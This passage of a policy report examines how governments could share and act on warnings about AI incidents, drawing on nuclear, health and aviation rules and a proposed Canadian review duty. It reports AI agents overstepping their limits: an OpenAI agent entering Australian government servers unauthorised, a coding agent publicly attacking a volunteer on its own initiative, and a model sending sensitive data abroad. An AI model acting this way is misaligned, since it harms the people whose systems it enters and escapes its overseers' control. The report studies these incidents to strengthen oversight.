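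Reducing the harm a government suffers for giving a warning (T) has proved harder. A government that turns travellers away must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it. This rule did not protect South Africa from travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021. Confidentiality works better when the harm comes from embarrassment or panic, as it does with banks. Aviation also reduces the harm through a no-blame principle, with international rules requiring investigators to look for causes rather than someone to punish.

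The World Bank tried to increase the aid that countries could expect after reporting an outbreak. It created an insurance fund for poor countries facing epidemics, which paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 in late April 2020. But payment depended on how many people had died and how far the disease had spread, so a country that reported early and contained its outbreak would have received nothing. An agreement on sharing influenza viruses was better designed. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus around the beginning of 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that use shared samples must give something in return, such as a share of their vaccines.

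Security agencies have a different reason to stay silent. In 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that the US National Security Agency had used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before telling Microsoft. A warning would have protected English hospitals, among many others, but the agency would have lost a valuable way of spying. An intelligence agency that discovers how to manipulate a rival's AI agents would face the same choice.

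With AI, the country that first learns of a harm is often not the country that suffers it. Under a rule like the health regulations, Australia would have had to report the Medicare breach, which it knew nothing about for 83 days. The nuclear convention suits AI better, because it also covers the activities of companies under a government's control. A similar AI treaty would have required the United States to warn Australia about OpenAI's agent. But the US government could have passed on only what OpenAI had told it, and it might have hesitated because an American company could lose customers and face regulation in other countries. Australia also had no equivalent of Sweden's monitors to alert it, since Services Australia had not noticed anything.

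### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Bessent had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The talks left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). This probably made the talks easier.

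Less than a week later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council describing one for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two terms may mean the same thing. An official deciding whether to use the channel would still want to know if the term covers an ordinary company's faulty customer-service agent.

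The two sides seem to have agreed that there should be a channel before agreeing on how it would work. A week after the announcement, Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reported that, in a speech released on 10 November, he said the two countries expected to arrange prompt alerts about serious incidents. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

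Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the channel. This omission is weak evidence of a problem, since official accounts of such meetings leave a lot out.

Both governments do have reasons to want it. Bessent told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thought Kimi, a Chinese model, had helped persuade Beijing that its own models were dangerous by sending sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If each side expects to need the other's warnings, it has a reason to give some of its own, which is a form of A that costs no money.

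EconoTimes describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche worries that, without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This danger is different from the one Australia faced. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese power station, a message within minutes saying that nobody had ordered it could be very valuable, even without technical detail. Canadian officials who wanted to check their own power stations would need that detail, and nothing in the public statements suggests that anyone would send it to them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September summit also produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, so preventing misunderstanding was evidently a large part of the purpose.

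Other governments could still benefit indirectly. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the mechanism set a precedent others might follow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two countries might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. Since that information would be safe to share with a rival, it should also be safe to share with other countries, such as Canada.

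### Singapore's pilot and the wider proposals

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a multilateral system on 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He wanted countries to share the lessons of serious AI incidents more systematically, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). His pilot would be voluntary and cover near misses as well as failures. It would start with shared categories of incident and a secure way to report them, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Norway and Finland promised talks between experts but set no timetable.

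Wong called for a "practical and flexible approach" in which interested countries go ahead together, as CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) reported. The AI incident reporting pilot could therefore start without the United States or China, but it would then lack the two governments best placed to demand information from the leading developers.

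A group of smaller countries could still learn something by pooling their own observations. Suppose an AI agent enters government systems in ten countries, and each country has a one-in-five chance of noticing. If those chances are independent, there is about an 89% chance that at least one country notices, and a shared report could then alert the others. The benefit is smaller if all ten share a weakness, such as not keeping suitable records of who visits their websites.

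A shared pilot also needs a common form for describing incidents, and the OECD framework by Perset and colleagues, which has 29 criteria, could serve as one. If Singapore and Norway both filled it in, an analyst could see that two incidents involved the same system, a connection they might miss in two free-form letters. Someone would still have to decide who sends the form, to whom and how soon.

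On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Including companies is useful because OpenAI, for example, can warn a foreign government without waiting for the US government. But without a deadline, a warning may come as late as OpenAI's did over Medicare.

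The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went much further on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four days earlier, Trump had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The nuclear convention took only five months, but it followed an accident that had contaminated much of Europe, and the Soviet Union wanted to repair its reputation. The United States might be more interested in a treaty limited to notification than in a general framework, since it has already agreed to the principle of notification with China.

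Another proposal would turn the network of government AI safety institutes into a rapid-response network. Nine countries and the European Union founded the network in November 2024 for research and joint testing. To handle emergencies, it would need staff on duty at all hours, secure communications and an agreement on who examines a faulty model. Unlike most embassies, the institutes have staff who could quickly judge whether an incident in one country matters in another. But many of them, like NHS Digital before WannaCry, can give advice but not orders. They also have to be told about an incident before they can respond, and Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. A rapid-response network would have responded sooner only if the security staff who opened the email had known to call the institute.

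### Deciding which AI incidents to pass on

All of these channels need a rule for deciding which incidents merit another government's attention. Gomez and colleagues proposed one and tested it on ten cases. They drew on rules for health, finance, nuclear safety and cyber security, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. An official works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate their response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

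One of the ten cases was Grok's sexualised images of real people.

| Criterion | What the official asks | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, for instance for military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did the model itself leak, or did its developer lose control? | No |
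| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Yes, so count the images together |
| 5. Harm | Is it a recognised kind of harm (5a), and is it severe or catastrophic (5b)? | Yes, when counted together |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Not needed for the result |
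| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? | Not needed for the result |

Grok therefore qualifies for escalation, which it would not have done without criterion 4. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, and escalation normally requires at least 4. But at the peak Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour, and Gomez and colleagues rated the total harm 4 or 5.

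That score is uncertain. Under a strict reading of the scale's written descriptions, Grok reached only level 3, though in several categories of harm at once. The scale has no descriptions suited to humiliation or distress, and no way to add up moderate harm across categories. A strict official could therefore have stopped at "alert". This might not matter much in practice, because an alert would still have informed other governments of what was happening.

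Five of the ten cases qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. It held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords. Little harm had followed, so most laws would not have covered the case, but it qualified under the near-miss criterion.

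The Medicare breach, which was not among the ten test cases, would be harder to classify. If it counts as a loss of the developer's control, it would go straight to escalation under criterion 3, even though nobody was hurt. But in one of the test cases, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work, apparently on its own initiative. Gomez and colleagues classified that case as loss of control and still gave it only an alert. Either an alert or an escalation would have been better for other governments than the silence that followed the Medicare breach.

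### What current rules miss

Gomez and colleagues used the same cases to identify four weaknesses in existing laws, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as they stood in April 2026.

Most of the legal definitions apply only after harm has occurred. A developer may see its model help a user with a biological weapon and never learn what the user did next. By the time anybody can confirm the harm, it will be too late to prevent it. The health regulations deal with this by requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox, and criterion 3 is modelled on this rule. This approach suits dangers that leave little time to act and could do severe, permanent damage, especially when the developer sees the cause but not the harm, and the victims can't tell what caused it.

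The laws also apply to incidents one at a time, so they can miss a large harm made up of small ones, as with Grok. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires European financial firms to assess computer failures together when they share a root cause. Doing this for AI would be harder when the incidents involve several developers, because no single company would see the whole pattern.

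Some thresholds are too vague to test and others are too high. A developer applying the AI Act's category for breaches of fundamental rights law would first have to list every such law and work out what a breach looks like in its own records. California's thresholds for casualties and damage are easy to apply but exclude a lot of harm. DORA again offers something in between, with measures that an engineer can mostly check on the day. They include whether a failure affects more than 10% of a firm's users or 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, reaches two or more EU countries or costs more than €100,000.

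The fourth weakness concerns harms with no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Counting these cases as an incident would create a permanent alert, but excluding them would mean governments are never told. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alert only when losses exceed a set level.

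For chatbots, the level would be hard to choose. An alarm set at 0.1% would sound only after about 200,000 more people a week showed such signs, which many would consider far too late. Developers would also have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. Gomez and colleagues admit that their eight criteria do not solve this problem.

Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and other assessors might have scored some of them differently. But the more general finding seems sound. An alarm depends on agreed definitions and on somebody having the data to apply them. For most kinds of AI incident, only the developer can see the danger early, and it has the least reason to report it.

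Even complete access to developers' records would leave gaps. Two of the test cases involved Russian influence campaigns, one of which used more than 280 websites to feed propaganda into the data that AI models learn from. Intelligence analysts, journalists and an independent audit of chatbots uncovered the campaigns. According to Gomez and colleagues, pooling every developer's data would not have revealed them.

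## Rules that oblige a government to act on a warning from abroad

A government that receives a warning about an epidemic, a nuclear accident or a computer flaw can usually decide that the danger doesn't concern it and do nothing. A rule requiring the government to respond to the warning might correct that, whereas better reporting of AI incidents would not. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have some experience with such rules.

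### American reactors after Fukushima

On 23 March 2011, twelve days after the tsunami struck Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered a review by six senior officials of whether American rules needed to change. They reported on 12 July in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011). Japanese crews were still trying to stop the radioactive release, and much of the information about the accident was missing or unreliable.

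The task force thought a similar accident was unlikely in the United States, but it still made 12 recommendations because it had also looked for weaknesses that American plants might share with Fukushima. If the officials had only needed to say whether the accident could happen in America, they could have answered that it was unlikely without recommending any changes.

NRC staff sorted the task force's 35 proposed actions into three tiers, according to Nuclear News (2012), and in March 2012 the agency issued three orders. The main one dealt with a weakness in rules that the NRC had made after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those rules had plants prepare for damage to part of one reactor unit, but the tsunami disabled several at once. NRC's *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012) therefore required every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool if all its reactors lost power together.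 It also set a timetable:

- Within 20 days, a company that could not comply, or thought a requirement unnecessary at its plant, had to say so and justify it.
- By 28 February 2013, companies with operating plants had to submit a full plan.
- They then had to report their progress every six months.
- They had to finish within two refuelling cycles of submitting the plan, and by 31 December 2016 at the latest.

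A company that wilfully broke the order risked criminal prosecution. The NRC reported that by October 2024 every American reactor had the extra equipment and the industry had stocked two regional centres with more. All the plants had also reanalysed their earthquake and flood hazards. The Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors* (2019) reported that in January 2019 the NRC told its staff to publish a permanent rule building on the orders.

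The industry's own association, NEI, puts the cost at more than $4 billion, or roughly $40 million per reactor, in *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*. It is hard to say whether this money was well spent. If a meltdown would cost $200 billion and the measures would avoid half of that, the cost rule justifies them only if the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country over the reactors' remaining life is above 4%. That is a high threshold for an accident the task force thought unlikely, although the equipment may also help in lesser emergencies.

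Miller and colleagues also found that some nuclear plants maintained voluntary guidelines less carefully than compulsory ones. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the industry voluntarily adopted guidelines for managing severe accidents. After the 2001 attacks, the NRC required a similar set for large fires and explosions. In 2011 inspectors found that some plants had kept up both. Others had treated the voluntary guidelines so casually that inspectors would have recorded multiple violations had the guidelines been compulsory. Companies seem to neglect safety guidelines sooner when nobody checks, although the compulsory set was newer, which may explain part of the difference. The task force did not conclude that the voluntary guidelines would have failed in an accident.

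The orders bound the companies, but the NRC chose to begin its review. If it had dismissed Fukushima as a Japanese problem, it could have declined to set up a task force.

### Europe's stress tests

In March 2011 EU leaders called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. All 14 countries with operating reactors took part voluntarily, as did Lithuania, which was dismantling its reactors. The companies that ran the plants first assessed them, and national regulators then wrote reports. Finally, teams made up mainly of experts from the member states reviewed the reports and visited 23 of the 58 sites.

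The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that the reviews found four reactors where operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Ten reactors had no earthquake instruments on site. National regulators saw no technical reason to close any plant, but nearly all the plants needed improvements, at an estimated total cost of €10–25 billion.

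The Commission also found that plants in many cases still lacked protections that countries had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, 33 and 26 years earlier. Governments had accepted the lessons, so a lack of follow-up explains the delay better than discounting does.

The stress tests relied on publicity for that follow-up, because the Commission had no legal power to order repairs. Each country promised an action plan by the end of 2012, and the Commission wanted most improvements in place by 2015. The European regulators' group, ENSREG, lists a continuous series of documents for Finland, from a progress report in September 2011 to a final report in March 2021. But Greenpeace (2021), which campaigns against nuclear power, noted that some countries had published no updates since 2015, so the public cannot tell whether those countries have finished the work.

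Nuclear regulators in general seem to have taken the accident seriously. *Nuclear Safety* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that regulators in all 16 countries it examined had taken steps to strengthen safety, including three with no operating reactors. "Taking steps" is a low standard, as was revising a protocol after Ebola. But in the United States and the EU, the steps included plans with set dates that outsiders could check.

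### Aircraft safety information

Aviation rules come closer to binding the government itself. The *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, explains how they work. If Kenya registers its first aircraft of a new Boeing model, it must tell the United States, the "state of design". The United States must then send Kenya any information it has found necessary to keep that model safe. Kenya, as the "state of registry", must either adopt the information or assess it and take appropriate action. It should also make sure reports of faults in its own aircraft reach Boeing.

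Through the registration step, the United States knows in advance which governments need a warning and which office in each will deal with it. Kenya's duty starts when the information arrives, wherever the accident that prompted it happened. Kenya must then decide what to do, though it can decide that no action is appropriate.

The weakness of these rules is that they rely on the sender's judgement. A regulator that adopted the American directive after the Lion Air crash, for example, would have learned nothing about MCAS from it. An ICAO Assembly working paper warns that political and economic interests may affect safety in a market where manufacturers answer to several legal systems. The rules do let a recipient go further than the sender, as some countries did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the United States.

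### A programme with no duty attached

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has collected lessons from foreign disasters without obliging anyone to use them. Its leaflet on the programme gives emergency managers an email address to contact about workshops and reports, but mentions no deadline or required response. FEMA says learning how other countries prepare can bring new ideas and "help validate our own domestic actions and decisions".

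The leaflet's mention of validation is a little worrying, because an official who attends a workshop hoping to confirm that the American approach is sound will probably come away thinking it is. The programme may well have helped people who already wanted to learn, but it gave others no reason to.

### Five parts of a duty for AI

These cases support a weaker version of the fifth step, in which better warning leads to earlier preparation where somebody is required to respond. Even that support is limited, because Fukushima was a huge accident that the whole world watched, while most AI incidents are small and obscure. Legislators could still combine parts of all four systems into a duty to review foreign AI incidents.

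Such rules would start by naming an office to receive every foreign report, at an address that somebody monitors day and night. Reports can fail to reach the right people even within one specialist agency. Miller and colleagues found NRC staff who were unaware of relevant information in another part of the agency, and they struggled to get electronic copies of key documents from before 2000. The office would therefore need a searchable record of past reports. It would also need the power to make other departments respond, which NHS Digital lacked before WannaCry.

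The office would have a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, to say whether the same thing could happen at home. It should also have to identify which of the same weaknesses exist at home, since the NRC's most useful work came from asking about those weaknesses.

A government that decided to do nothing would have to publish its reason, much as American nuclear companies had to justify any claim that a requirement was unnecessary. It should name a specific difference between the two countries and state who checked it. This requirement is meant to counter differencing, the habit of dismissing a failure elsewhere by pointing to differences. An official could still write that the country's systems are different, but a journalist or opposition politician could then ask how. A parliamentary committee or national auditor would have to enforce the deadlines, because nobody can fine a government for missing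 its own.

Triggers fixed in advance would decide when the duty applies, so their wording matters. "An AI agent gets into any outside organisation's systems without permission" would have covered the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and excluded most trivial errors. "An AI agent enters a government system" would have missed that breach, because Hugging Face is a company. "An AI agent does something unauthorised" would require the office to review thousands of trivial errors. A further trigger, borrowed from aviation, could cover any serious fault in an AI product that the government itself uses, but the government would have to keep a list of those products.

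Finally, the office would run exercises based on foreign incidents. Featherstone found that disaster authorities increasingly use simulations, which let officials take risks and learn safely. If Australian officials had rehearsed the Hugging Face breach in July as though it had happened to them, they would probably have noticed that nobody was checking Services Australia's security inbox often enough.

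### How the duty would work in Canada

If Canada had had such a duty on 24 September 2026, when Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach, the announcement would clearly have triggered it. The Canadian office would most have needed to know the method the agent used. OpenAI explained in an email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, that the agent had no account or password but made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It could then read parts of the site's program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server.

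| Deadline | What the office does | Whom it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Tells every department to keep its website access records | Australia, for the software and method; OpenAI, whether its agents have touched any Canadian government system |
| 28 September | Lists public portals that pass visitors' requests to a government server | Departments; other developers, with the same question |
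| 1 October | Tests those portals; takes any that fail offline; searches the records for similar requests | The portals' owners and software suppliers |
| 8 October | Answers "could this happen here?" in writing | The responsible minister, for a decision on what to do |
| 24 October | Publishes the answer, leaving out any flaw still open | The national auditor, to check that the work was done |

Saving the records comes first because 97 days had passed since the breach, and a department that deleted its records after 90 days would already have lost those for 19 June. The office should also look beyond health portals, because Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent might have compromised three other Australian government systems.

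OpenAI might reply that it did not yet know, because its review of past agent activity was unfinished. The office should then ask for a date by which it would know and a promise to report later findings. If no reply came by 8 October, the office should state that in its written answer and rely on Canada's own tests and records.

Testing 40 portals for two days each at C$1,000 a day would cost C$80,000. The tests would be worth doing if the chance of a similar breach was above 0.8%, assuming a possible loss of C$20 million, half of it avoidable.

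### Objections to the duty

Officials who must answer every foreign warning may stop taking any of them seriously. The office can reduce this risk by doing most of the reading itself. Suppose it receives 600 reports a year, spends half an hour on each, and gives 30 of them a full 40-hour review. That takes 1,500 hours, or about one full-time job. Departments would hear from the office at most 30 times a year, and less often if it grouped incidents with the same cause.

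A duty to respond can also produce measures that do little good. After Three Mile Island, the NRC adopted some measures that it later removed because they added little safety. Its Fukushima task force therefore considered only matters connected with the accident. An AI office should likewise limit its response to matters connected with the incident abroad, and should review its measures after a few years.

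Reviews can also become a formality. Brian Martin could have met any deadline after the Dubai tower fire by writing that such a fire shouldn't happen in Britain. To guard against this, the Canadian timetable includes a test of actual portals, and someone outside the office should read the answers. Europe's stress tests give some grounds for hope because they exposed work left unfinished after earlier accidents, but they also suggest that such work can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody checks.

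For a small country, even one full-time post may be hard to justify. In aviation, according to ICAO's manual, governments without enough staff can pool them in a regional body or hire qualified inspectors, though each government remains responsible for the result. Several Pacific island states could similarly share one office to read reports and question developers, while each tested its own websites. Miller and colleagues thought that international cooperation generally took few resources and sometimes saved them. But Featherstone found that disaster authorities suffer from frequent staff changes and short-term planning as well as a lack of money, so a shared office would need secure funding to avoid the same problems.

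None of this would give Canada any power over OpenAI. An aviation regulator can keep a dangerous aircraft out of its airspace, but a government that stops buying a developer's products can still be reached by that developer's agents over the internet. The duty would therefore help most with dangers that a government can reduce by itself, such as flaws in its own websites, and least with faults in the model. A developer could also ignore the office's questions. If several governments had published the dates of their unanswered questions, their legislators could more easily argue for a law like the EU's, which lets the authorities demand an answer.
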